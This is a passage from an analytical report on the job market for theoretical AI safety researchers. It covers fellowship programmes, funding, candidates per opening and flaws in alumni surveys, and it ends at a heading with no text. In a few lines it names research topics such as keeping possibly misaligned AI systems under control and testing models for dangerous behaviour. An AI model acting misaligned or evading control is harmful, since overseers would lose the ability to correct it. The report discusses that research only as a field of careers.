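AI companies employ some theorists too. Jonah Brown-Cohen, at Google DeepMind, published a new protocol for debate in 2025 with AISI's Geoffrey Irving. The company's safety teams include a Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study when an AI system would have an incentive to behave in unwanted ways. McAleese's figure of 30 technical safety FTEs at Google DeepMind doesn't separate theory from experiment. A reasonable guess is that most of the theory there is done as part of broader research jobs, as with the researcher who does theory one day a week.

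The figures are least complete for universities. One academic group in McAleese's table, Vincent Conitzer's, has eight FTEs, as many as all three agent foundations organisations combined. It works on multi-agent alignment, much of it through game theory. A 2025 paper by Conitzer, Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld is about games between programs that can simulate one another before deciding what to do. Adding this group would raise the broad count of theorists from 30 to 38. But university groups usually consist mostly of PhD students and postdocs, so eight FTEs could mean only one permanent job, the professor's.

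For a fellow with the right background, a university may still offer the best chance of several uninterrupted years of research. A PhD lasts longer than any fellowship or extension, and it doesn't depend on a vacancy at an alignment organisation. But the supervisor and department must accept the topic. A project on the complexity theory of debate would look familiar to a computer science department, while it might be harder to find a department that would accept one on what it means for an agent to trust its successor.

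### Research on grants

Theorists without an employer need grants, and few can rely on them for long. One apparent exception is Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts and whether engineers could build something similar into AI. McAleese lists Byrnes as a one-person organisation dating from 2021, and Arb Research reports that the Astera Institute funds the work. If that support is dependable, Byrnes effectively has a long-term position. Even well-known researchers can't count on such support, as Demski went months without funding in 2024.

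Groups can spread the risk over several funders. Arb Research lists four for Kosoy's agenda: two philanthropic ones, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, and two British public bodies, AISI and ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency). CORAL might therefore survive if one of them lost interest. But it offers further fellowships only if it has the money, which suggests that it still can't promise newcomers much.

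Both British bodies have programmes for this kind of research. AISI's Alignment Project gives grants to researchers outside the institute. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is part of a wider approach that requires a guarantee, based on a mathematical model of the world, that an AI system's output meets a formal safety specification. Much of that work is proof and formal modelling, but it also includes building software tools. Arb Research estimates that the whole approach employs 10 to 100 full-time equivalents worldwide, funded by ARIA and several others. The estimate does not separate theorists from engineers, or long-term jobs from project-funded ones.

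In 2025 Dovetail had an ARIA grant to pay for more team members over the following year. It offered ten-week fellowships that it might extend to a full year, and *Research Fellowship (2025)* gives the pay as the equivalent of £36,000 a year. Dovetail raised this to £62,400 for 2026, but the mid-August deadline meant it could not extend the fellowships to a full year.

Those dates would fit a single grant of about a year. There may also have been a second grant, since the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) described the ARIA funding as recent in an April notice.

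A long-term post at the 2026 rate would cost £124,800 in pay over two years, before tax and other employment costs. That is not a large sum for a government agency, but Dovetail would need to have it, or be confident of getting it, before offering anyone two years of work. Whether Altair and Harwood now hold long-term positions depends on what funding followed the grant that ended in August.

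## How to tell whether there are too many trainees

About four long-term posts open up each year if theorists hold 12 in total, and about nine if they hold 30. Both estimates depend on a growth rate that may not apply to theory. Either way, a single MATS cohort could contain more aspiring theorists than there are openings in a year, but that alone doesn't make the programmes too big. Some fellows want other work, and employers who can recognise a good theorist only by working with one need more candidates than posts. Employers may also turn fellows down for lacking a skill or experience, which smaller cohorts would not fix.

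### Numbers, skills and seniority

A "mismatch" between fellows and jobs can mean that there are more fellows than openings, that fellows lack the skills the openings require, or that they are too junior. Any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose ten fellows finish in the same summer, all able to do ARC's research with little help, and employers have two openings for such people. Further training would still leave eight of them without one of these posts. To fix the shortage, either somebody has to pay for more posts or the programmes have to take fewer people.

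Suppose ten fellows are looking for work and employers have ten junior openings, but the jobs require testing mathematical ideas on trained networks, as much of Timaeus's work does. If the fellows have proved good theorems but never trained a network, the posts may stay empty. The programmes could help fill them by teaching more engineering or admitting people who already know it, but making cohorts smaller would not.

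The ten openings might instead be for people who can choose a research problem and supervise others. Fellows who have only worked on a mentor's problem couldn't fill them, however good their mathematics. They would need several more years of research, so the remedy is to fund longer junior posts or recruit established researchers from other fields. Cutting the fellowships would eventually make this shortage worse, because some of today's fellows would have become supervisors.

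The best evidence on hiring comes from interviews that MATS's John Teichman held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. They described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Even an organisation with money to spare can add only a few juniors per senior researcher before the mentoring suffers, so it hires people who need almost no supervision. A shortage of seniors can therefore cause a shortage of junior posts, which looks like too many trainees to anyone who counts only juniors.

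Teichman also found a mismatch of skills, though it may not last. Employers mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, researchers who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. Good theorists are often closer to Connectors, who originate new ideas and agendas. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. But this is a forecast, and when a reader asked how accurate MATS's similar report from 2024 had been, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked. The interviews also covered the field in general, not employers of theorists in particular.

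Vacancy records would help to distinguish the three problems. One suggestion in the discussion under Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, was to record how long vacancies last, how often employers re-advertise them and how many people apply per hire, and to ask managers why a search failed. If there are too many fellows, junior posts should fill quickly and employers should turn away people they would gladly have hired. If there are too few senior candidates, junior posts should still fill quickly, but senior ones should stay open. A skills mismatch would leave even junior posts open despite many applications. Nobody in the discussion pointed to public data of this kind, so for now a count of people and posts must be used instead.

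### How many people compete for each opening

Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, modelled academic hiring by adding two kinds of opening: replacements for professors who leave and new posts created when universities expand. The same calculation works for theorists. Let P be the number of long-term theory posts, g their yearly growth rate and t the share of post-holders who leave theory each year. The number of openings in a year is then

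O = P(g + t)

A theorist who moves from CORAL to ARC doesn't count towards t, because the move creates one vacancy and fills another. If E people finish fellowships in a year and a share s of them want a theory post, the number of candidates per opening is

R = sE/O

MATS's summer 2026 cohort had at most 36 theory fellows. With the narrow count of 12 posts, a growth rate of 21% and turnover of 10%, the number of openings is O = 12 × (0.21 + 0.10) = 3.7. If all 36 fellows want a theory post, the number of candidates per opening is R = 9.7. With 30 posts, O rises to 9.3 and R falls to 3.9. If there are 30 posts and only 30% of the fellows want one, R is 1.2.

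One cohort is smaller than a full year's intake, because MATS now runs three cohorts a year and other programmes train theorists too. The table therefore also shows results for 100 entrants, a rough guess at the yearly total across all programmes.

| Entrants and share who want a theory post | Candidates per opening, 12 posts | Candidates per opening, 30 posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 36 entrants, all | 9.7 | 3.9 |
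| 36 entrants, 30% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 entrants, all | 26.9 | 10.8 |
| 100 entrants, 30% | 8.1 | 3.2 |

The answers range from 1.2 to 26.9 because most of the inputs are uncertain. The figure of 36 comes from MATS's records but is only an upper limit. The two values of P come from McAleese's estimates of staff numbers, and the turnover rate is an assumption.

The 30% is also only an illustration. At least 17 of the 36 had also chosen the empirical track, so they were open to other work, though they may still have preferred theory. The share can change with the job market, because people stop wanting jobs they don't expect to get. A low R could therefore mean that few fellows ever wanted to be theorists, or that most of them gave up.

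The growth rate matters most, but McAleese's 21% estimate isn't specific to theory. He got it by fitting an exponential curve to staff numbers across all of technical AI safety from 2010 to 2025, and most of those people do empirical work. One reader thought the latest data points looked more like growth levelling off. McAleese replied that the year wasn't over and that some of 2025's new organisations were still missing from the data.

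For theory, 21% yearly growth is probably too high an estimate. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, it removed up to ten posts from a group that now has about a dozen. With 12 posts, growth accounts for 2.5 of the 3.7 yearly openings, so without it there would be 1.2 openings a year and 30 candidates for each. If posts disappear faster than people leave, there are no openings, and theorists who have lost their jobs compete with new fellows for the next ones.

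A ratio for one year also leaves out everyone still looking from earlier years. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives an example in which 500 new PhDs want academic jobs each year and 100 jobs open. After five years, as many as 2,000 people could be competing for the next 100 jobs. With 36 aspiring theorists and 3.7 openings a year, about 97 people would be without a post after three years if none of them gave up. In the most favourable case in the table, four or five people would be without one.

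### Is theory more crowded than the rest of AI safety?

Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. At the same growth and turnover rates as before, McAleese's 604 full-time equivalents would yield about 187 openings a year, or 11 to 13 fellows per opening.

This is close to the figure of 10.8 for theory with 100 entrants and 30 posts. The job market may therefore be no more crowded for theorists than for other fellows, even though there are far fewer theory jobs.

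The estimate for the whole field is probably too high, because McAleese's count misses many researchers. Doubling the number of posts would halve the ratio. The fellows may also include some policy researchers, who would apply for jobs outside McAleese's technical count. Zurek had been around AI safety for only four months and warned that much of the evidence came from a few organisations, particularly MATS.

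Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet often take fewer people than they have room for. This could mean that few applicants are good enough, or that the programmes can't tell which ones are. Overall, Zurek agrees with Teichman that there are many young researchers but a shortage of senior researchers and research managers. AI security is also short of people.

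### The comparison with engineering PhDs

Universities have had the same problem for decades. In *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013) measured it with a number from epidemiology, the basic reproductive number (R₀), which is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. In their version, R₀ is the number of new PhDs that one professor produces over a career, which they estimated at 7.8 for engineering in the United States. If the number of professorships stays constant, only one of those graduates can replace the professor, so about 12.8% of PhDs can become professors. They concluded that many fields were producing far more PhDs than universities could absorb.

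Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. They divided each year's new PhDs by the number of professors and multiplied by an average career of 20 years:

R₀ = 20E/P

This is the formula for R with no growth, a turnover of one-twentieth a year and every graduate wanting a professorship. There are then P/20 openings a year, so R is E divided by P/20, or 20E/P. The average was 8.1, or about a one-in-eight chance of a professorship. The chance fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then stayed between about 11% and 12%. Engineering has therefore had eight or nine graduates per opening for years, and theory's 9.7 is not unusual by that standard.

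That comparison makes theory look better than it is, though, because the 9.7 includes 21% growth. Under the assumptions Roy and colleagues used for engineering, 36 entrants and 12 posts would give an R₀ of 60.

A post at Discover Magazine objected that Larson and colleagues treated every PhD graduate as a would-be professor. Many graduates choose other careers, so an R₀ well above 1 could be healthy. Larson and colleagues mentioned these graduates but did not estimate their number. Roy and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey of 3,253 graduate students in which fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. If that were true of engineers, there would be about four candidates per post. The same correction applies to theory, but nobody has published a survey of how many theory fellows want to stay in theory.

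The engineering figures also show how much R₀ depends on how a field is defined. Environmental engineering alone has an R₀ of 17.3, the highest of any discipline that Roy and colleagues examined. But some universities report their environmental engineers under a joint category with civil engineering, and when Roy and colleagues combined the categories, the figure fell to 6.3. Including Timaeus and Simplex among the theorists has a similar effect.

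The analogy works best for how trainees multiply. MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. A mentor who took 1.2 fellows a year would train 7.8 in six and a half years, as many as an engineering professor trains in a career.

The comparison with engineering PhDs works less well for stability and the time trainees invest. MIRI closed a whole team, which universities rarely do, but in a growing field one mentor can have several successors. A fellow who finds no theory job has usually spent months on the attempt, whereas an engineering PhD takes years.

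### Why some surplus is useful

Applications are a poor guide to who will become a good theorist, so programmes have a reason to admit more fellows than there are openings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that no feature of an application strongly predicted mentors' later ratings in all three cohorts. MATS concluded that it could at best identify applicants who were unlikely to succeed, and that ranking those in the top fifth was "largely guesswork". Scores on a standard coding test predicted whom MATS admitted, but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of them.

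First impressions are unreliable too. In LawrenceC (2023), *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an anonymous senior researcher scored 60 people they had met as juniors on how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most scores lay between 5 and 8. The two who now seemed most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early scores from memory, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

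A programme can deal with this uncertainty by admitting more people than employers will hire, so that employers can choose the best based on their work. Suppose there are three openings, fellows' abilities follow a bell curve and a fellowship reveals them perfectly. The best three of six fellows would on average be 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.3 for the best three of 15 and 1.7 for the best three of 30. Adding nine fellows to the first six would therefore raise the average ability of those hired by 0.6 standard deviations, while adding another 15 would raise it by only 0.4. At MATS's rate for early 2027, those last 15 fellows would cost $288,000 in stipends.

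Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more the best researchers achieve than the rest. Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, defended this approach in the comments on Thomas-Walters's post. A course might admit 15 people mainly for the sake of the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined, though this was only the commenter's rough impression. It admits all 15 partly because the organisers can't tell in advance who those three will be. The commenter also couldn't recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted finishing in the top tenth, so the argument supports admitting more of the applicants who are hard to tell apart, but not lowering the admission standard for everyone.

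Employers left to themselves may try out too few newcomers. An employer who hires a novice pays for the trial, but if the novice turns out to be excellent, other employers can see it and make a better offer. Hiring someone with a known, mediocre record is safer. *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) found this pattern in four decades of data on football managers. More than a fifth of the experienced managers whom clubs hired were worse than the average recent novice. About 40% fell below the hiring standard that would have maximised the average ability of working managers in the long run. Replacing them with novices would have raised that average by a modest 0.1 standard deviations. A donor who funds fellowships can make up for some of this reluctance, because any employer can hire the fellows who do well.

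Unlike football managers, theorists don't get results every week. Beth Barnes, who had hired researchers for ARC's evaluations project, told LawrenceC that even long work trials left a lot of uncertainty. Barnes said that how fast someone would improve mattered most but was harder to judge than their current skill, and that performance depended heavily on things like how much attention Barnes had given them. Some of Teichman's interviewees said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. That distinction matters particularly in theory, where a fellow may spend the whole programme on a question that the mentor framed.

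Other interviewees wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. Such short trials might suit a team that runs quick experiments, but they would suit theory badly, because Altair estimates that people working part-time need about six weeks to get up to speed on a problem. If a fellowship reveals only part of a theorist's ability, a surplus of trainees helps less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the mentor's verdict and true ability, all the gains in the bell-curve example would halve.

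Having too many trainees is also bad for the fellows who don't get posts. Spending one summer finding out whether theory suits them is reasonable, provided they know their odds of getting a post. It is harder to justify if they find out only after a fellowship, a year's extension and then a ten-week visit to an employer.

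## Where alumni of these programmes end up

In 2026 MATS advertised that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. A study of nine fellowships found about the same figure. Both cover fellows of every kind, and no public dataset separates out those who did theory, so the published figures can't show how many theory fellows are still paid to do theory. The few individual histories that programmes have published suggest that theorists who stay often work in universities, at organisations they founded, or on short-term funding.

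### Staying in AI safety and staying in theory

A programme's retention rate is the share of its alumni who still work in AI safety, in any role, at a given time. Its theory placement rate is the share who hold a paid post in which they do theoretical research. A hypothetical cohort of 20 theory fellows, two years after their programme, shows how much the two rates can differ.

| What the fellow does now | Fellows | Still in AI safety | Paid to do theory |
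|---|---:|---|---|
| Theoretical research, paid | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments on AI models | 8 | Yes | No |
| AI policy or running programmes | 3 | Yes | No |
| Theoretical research, unpaid | 3 | Yes | No |
| Work outside AI safety | 4 | No | No |

Sixteen of the 20 theory fellows still work in AI safety, a retention rate of 80%, but only two have a paid theory post, a theory placement rate of 10%. The programme could truthfully advertise its retention rate without mentioning how few of its fellows have theory jobs.

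A rate of 10% isn't necessarily bad. If only five of the 20 wanted to stay in theory, two of those five succeeded, and the eight who run experiments may be doing what they hoped to. But the rate could also overstate how many have long-term positions. If one of the two paid theorists is on a ten-week visit to ARC, only one fellow in 20 has one. Interpreting either rate requires knowing what kind of work alumni do, how long their funding lasts and what they originally wanted, but existing surveys mostly record whether people work in AI safety.

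### MATS's 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. The survey's headline figure of 78% combines these two groups. One respondent (1.4%) was working or interning on making AI more capable.

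The 78% includes people in very different situations. An independent researcher might have a comfortable grant or be living on savings. One respondent called the life "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. The 49% includes interns as well as staff. When MATS asked about job applications, 54% had got past a first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. At most 25 people, about a third of the respondents, had therefore accepted a job, though others may have started a PhD or founded an organisation.

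The people who didn't reply are a bigger problem. If the 72 respondents are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all. About 56 respondents (78%) worked on alignment, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. It was probably below 78%, because alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer their old programme's survey, but we can't tell from the survey how far below.

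MATS didn't break down the results by type of research. Among the sample answers, one respondent clearly had a theory job, doing "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's agent foundations team. That June, MIRI announced that the team was leaving. Such a respondent would have raised both the retention rate and the theory placement rate on the day of the survey but might have had no salary a few months later, so a single survey is a poor way to find out who has a long-term position.

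### What eighteen extension fellows were doing

A smaller follow-up shows that "working in AI safety" can mean less than full-time work. MATS contacted 36 fellows about five months after an extension that ran from April to July 2024, and 18 responded. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full time on AI safety and another four (22%) were doing some safety work, for a combined retention rate of 83%.

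The same people look less settled when sorted by employer. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, one person (6%) worked at a technical safety organisation and another had co-founded one. Three people (17%) had no paid work. Elsewhere in its retrospective, MATS says that about 17% had found work at established organisations, a figure that may include jobs outside AI safety.

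These fellows had passed two rounds of selection, first for MATS and then for its extension, which accepted 72% of 50 applicants. Nearly all of those who described their plans at the end hoped to join an existing organisation as their first or second choice. MATS noted that there were fewer positions than researchers who wanted them, and some fellows were considering another round of MATS as their best realistic option. The retrospective doesn't separate theorists from the rest, but if a group chosen this carefully had trouble finding jobs in a field where most jobs are empirical, theorists are unlikely to have found it easier.

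### Why the 2025 survey's table can't be right

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, it counted 446 fellows in total. The published table covers 106 of the respondents, all from the fourth cohort onwards. In the table, a cohort number ending in .1 marks an extension, and a frontier lab is a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

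| Latest cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.0 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 94% | 100% |

As headcounts, the last two columns are 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people would have to be at both. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic could reasonably be counted in both columns, but it isn't credible that three-quarters of the respondents had such jobs.

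The commentary below the table doesn't match it either. MATS writes that 50% to 80% or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, work at an AI safety non-profit or company, but the figures in the table are 83% to 100%. MATS also writes that alumni credit it most often with connections and a stronger CV, ahead of skills, but in the accompanying list research or technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30 and professional connections with 24.

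The dates make the last row especially doubtful. MATS held the closing symposium for its summer 2025 cohort on August 22 (MATS, 2025). According to its *Summer 2025* page, extensions begin about two weeks after the main programme. The table lists all 18 people in the row for 8.1 as being at a frontier lab, but they could have been only a few weeks into their extensions when the quarter ended.

The row for 5.1 covers the same extension as the follow-up of 18 fellows. In December 2024, MATS had found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a frontier lab and then did so, although one person had taken a technical job outside safety at such a lab. By the following autumn, all four survey respondents from that extension were supposedly at frontier labs. An error in the data is a simpler explanation than four people changing jobs in that time. Perhaps the analysis counted any answer about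 frontier labs as a yes, or fellows gave their mentor's employer as their own.

In its overview of the analyses, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and recommends using the results only as an upper bound. They are an upper bound only if the answers were coded correctly. Until MATS explains or corrects the two columns, they can't be used as evidence of where its alumni work. The table also doesn't distinguish between research tracks.

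### What LinkedIn shows about 647 fellows

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni, so it didn't depend on their replies. They came from nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job, and included 218 people from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS, as well as alumni of programmes in AI governance and journalism. About 80% of the 647 were still working in AI safety.

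Clay produced that figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide which jobs counted. When a reader, surprised that it was so high, asked for the definition, Clay replied that there was no formal one and that the process had involved some "eyeballing". Clay considers the figure only a rough indication.

The sample probably inflates the rate. It includes only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has gone back to banking has less reason to list it than someone applying for safety jobs. It also includes people who were still on a fellowship. Clay pointed out that MATS had reported a similar rate, but the two figures aren't fully independent, because a third of the profiles were from MATS.

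The data on repeat fellowships are firmer, since a profile either lists a second fellowship or doesn't. Clay found that 72 of the 647 people (11.1%) later did another fellowship. The rate was 6.9% for MATS (15 of 218), 9.7% for PIBBSS (3 of 31) and 20.2% for ERA, another research fellowship (17 of 84). The PIBBSS figure is very uncertain because, with only 31 people, three repeats are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

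These rates may be underestimates for theorists. People still on their first fellowship had not yet had the chance to do a second, and Clay suspects that fellows often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. A ten-week visit to ARC or a few months at Kosoy's group might not look like a fellowship on LinkedIn, even though it is another short placement for the theorist.

Clay thought a repeat rate above 10% seemed inefficient. One reader disagreed, arguing that a fellowship is a way to pay for a career change, which might take one person three months and another six. For theory this is a good argument, since a fellow may need weeks just to understand the problem. But some people take a second fellowship to finish learning and others because nobody has offered them a job, and a LinkedIn profile doesn't show the reason.

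### Known destinations of theory fellows

Without separate data on theory fellows, the best available evidence is in retrospectives and alumni pages. PIBBSS's retrospectives are the most useful because they list each fellow's project, which shows who was doing theory. There seems to be no comparable public follow-up of MATS's theory streams or Dovetail's fellows.

At least six of the 18 PIBBSS fellows in 2023 did theoretical or conceptual work. Cecilia Wood, for example, asked whether a less aggressive kind of optimisation would survive in agents that can change their own goals. Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything. Soto found an algorithm with many of the desired properties, but it lacked some important ones.

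In *Retrospective* (2024), Nora and Dusan, who ran that year's programme, name several places that fellows went next. These include another fellowship (Astra), two research organisations (Apart and the Transformative Futures Institute) and PIBBSS itself. Nora and Dusan don't say who went where, so readers can't tell how many of the six theorists went on to do theory.

Paid theory posts are the hardest destination to document. Apart from the MATS alumnus at MIRI, the closest examples are the 2023 fellows who became PIBBSS affiliates. An affiliateship is too short to count as a long-term post, even if the affiliate worked only on theory.

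More alumni are known to have joined large employers, but their work there is not known. PIBBSS reports that some found safety positions at Anthropic and OpenAI, and PrincInt adds AISI, where theorists are a small minority. Among the 2024 fellows, Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research into AI safety, which PIBBSS considers one of that year's successes. Clarke's project was already empirical. It showed that the features interpretability researchers extract from language models tend to occur together, whereas a simpler account would have them occur independently.

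MATS publishes testimonials that name employers. One on the MATS home page is from Cody Rushing, who worked with Redwood Research on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. Such testimonials show that the programme can lead to this kind of work, but because MATS chooses which ones to publish, they can't show how often it does.

Founders are easier to trace. MATS alumni co-founded Timaeus and Simplex, and Altair, another MATS alumnus, leads Dovetail. By McAleese's count, these three groups had half of the full-time equivalents in theory, broadly defined (15 of 30). Their share of secure jobs is probably smaller, because some of the work at Dovetail and Timaeus is temporary or hourly.

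PIBBSS also lists Simplex as the work of its alumni. Both claims can be true, since one founder may have attended both programmes or two founders may have attended one each. But anyone who added up the programmes' success stories would count Simplex twice.

Published career histories of theorists often include universities. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a 2024 fellow, was already an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Liokumovich worked on singular learning theory, deriving further terms in a formula for the free energy, which Bayesian statisticians use to weigh a model's fit against its complexity. PIBBSS expected Liokumovich to continue working with alignment researchers and perhaps to supervise PhD students in AI safety. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who combined automated planning with language models to get measurable safety guarantees, received an informal offer of a postdoc at a leading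 university. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent planned to stay in graduate school and apply game theory and decision theory to AI safety.

These alumni have, or may soon have, the several years of funding that alignment organisations seldom offer theorists, though Liokumovich already had it before the fellowship. A professor who takes up an alignment problem can contribute to the research without needing one of the field's scarce jobs.

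The 2024 retrospective lists no next job for two other theorists, Magdalena Wache and Mateusz Bagiński. Wache worked on factored space models, which describe how causes at one level of abstraction relate to causes at another, and wrote a full paper that PIBBSS praised for its polish. Bagiński investigated what drives the mental activity by which minds achieve goals. It was probably too early to know what they would do next, and the omission doesn't mean that either left the field.

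Programmes' own accounts rarely include people who leave the field. One respondent to the MATS survey had become a postdoc on topics unrelated to alignment and thought about alignment in their spare time. Other alumni never intended to become researchers. Shaun Raviv, for example, spent the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship preparing to write about AI safety as a journalist. A theory placement rate for the whole PIBBSS cohort would wrongly count him as a theorist who failed to find a post.

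### Would they have got there anyway?

Even a perfect list of destinations wouldn't show how much difference a programme made, because it wouldn't show what the fellows would have done otherwise. MATS accepts fewer than one in ten applicants, and those it accepts would often have done well elsewhere.

In 2024, MATS asked alumni how the programme had affected their publications. It reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers hides how many people were fairly sure. Smaller shares said the programme had brought publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. These answers don't cover jobs, and few people can say reliably what they would have published without the programme.

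The answers about new organisations are more specific. One alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". According to the reply about Timaeus, its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

Another respondent, who mentioned working on something for ARC, thought that without MATS they would have spent more time learning to code and would probably have done some agent foundations research later. MATS seems mainly to have brought their theory work forward.

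PIBBSS can more credibly claim to have changed careers, because it recruits people who might never have considered alignment. After the first fellowship in 2022, its organisers judged that it had made a significant difference to 12 of its 20 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Some had changed their research direction or taken new jobs. This was the organisers' assessment of their own programme, however, and they admitted that it was largely too early to say who would stay. They later said they believed the 2023 cohort had done better in this respect, but gave no number.

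Figures from BlueDot suggest that the number of alumni working in AI safety can be much larger than the number who are there because of the programme. BlueDot runs introductory courses, which are shorter and much less selective than MATS. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 graduates of that year's course were working roughly full time on AI safety by 2024, compared with 18 participants when it began. From graduates' survey answers and the career plans they had stated in 2022, BlueDot itself estimated that only 20 of the 105 newcomers, about one in five, wouldn't have been in AI safety without the course. It believed it had helped the other 85 to have an impact sooner.

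The fraction could be higher or lower for a theory fellowship. Three months with a mentor should influence people more than an introductory course does, but applicants in agent foundations are usually committed already.

If employers fill a fixed number of long-term theory posts each year, about four, a fellowship that helps one person into such a post keeps someone else out of it. The fellowship changes the fellow's career but not the number of theorists, and the field gains only if the person hired is better than the one who would otherwise have got the job. Fellows who found organisations or bring their own university salaries do add posts. A survey of fellowship winners alone can't measure these effects.

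A more informative survey could ask alumni one question two years after they finish: "Are you paid to do research that is mainly proof, formal modelling or conceptual argument, and if so, when does the funding end?" The first half would give the theory placement rate, and the second would show how many of the posts are long-term. To learn how much the fellowship itself changed these outcomes, programmes would have to ask applicants who narrowly missed a place the same question.

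MATS already has a comparison group for the 36 theory applicants who got offers for summer 2026: the 39 on the waiting list. The comparison would be imperfect because not all the applicants wanted a theory stream and mentors preferred those they chose. The sample would also be small. If about a fifth of each group would get paid theory posts without help from MATS, the programme would have to raise its fellows' rate by about 26 percentage points for the difference to show up reliably. Combining four cohorts of that size would reduce the detectable difference to about 13 points.

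## Why employers and funders take on few theorists

Employers take on few theorists mainly because few people can supervise them and because it takes longer to judge a new theorist's ability than a new experimenter's. Funders have tended to prefer proposals that fit research agendas they already know. AI systems can now prove major theorems, which probably reduces demand for junior theorists even if it makes theory more useful.

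### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In May 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues described MATS's three types of researcher in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Connectors originate agendas that link theoretical arguments about AI to experiments that people can run. Iterators use the result of each experiment to choose the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but achieve more by managing people and projects. Many experienced researchers combine these types.

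A Connector need not be a theorist. The examples that yams and colleagues give include Paul Christiano of ARC but also Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who is best known for research on controlling misaligned AI systems. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but unlike Iterators, they choose those experiments based on their own theoretical ideas.

Not every theorist is a Connector. A fellow who spends ten weeks on a proof that ARC needs is carrying out somebody else's agenda, much as an Iterator would, but MATS describes Iterators as strong empiricists, so the fellow fits none of the three types. More demand for Connectors would therefore help theorists who have original ideas and can test them, but it might not help those whose main strength is proving things.

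### What employers and funders wanted in early 2024

Yams and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. Safety teams at AI companies most wanted Iterators, as did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. None of these three kinds of employer had Connectors among its top two needs.

Small organisations took on few theorists because most were founded by one Connector to pursue an idea, and the founder needed people to carry out that idea rather than people with other ideas. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. When asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people had ideas that weren't.

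Funders of independent researchers said they had enough talented applicants. They wanted more proposals in a few directions they already considered promising, such as the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new ones. Someone with a new theoretical agenda would therefore have had trouble getting either a job or a grant. Universities also mostly wanted Iterators, but they were somewhat more welcoming because they valued Connectors more than AI companies or small organisations did.

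Yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, and MATS decided to favour Iterators in its own selection. In a footnote, Yams and colleagues added that they believed there were few opportunities in theory remote from current AI systems. Kidd expanded the footnote after readers objected that the report had overlooked this kind of theory. The footnote is based on an impression formed by talking to many employers, not on a count of vacancies.

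### What had changed by late 2025

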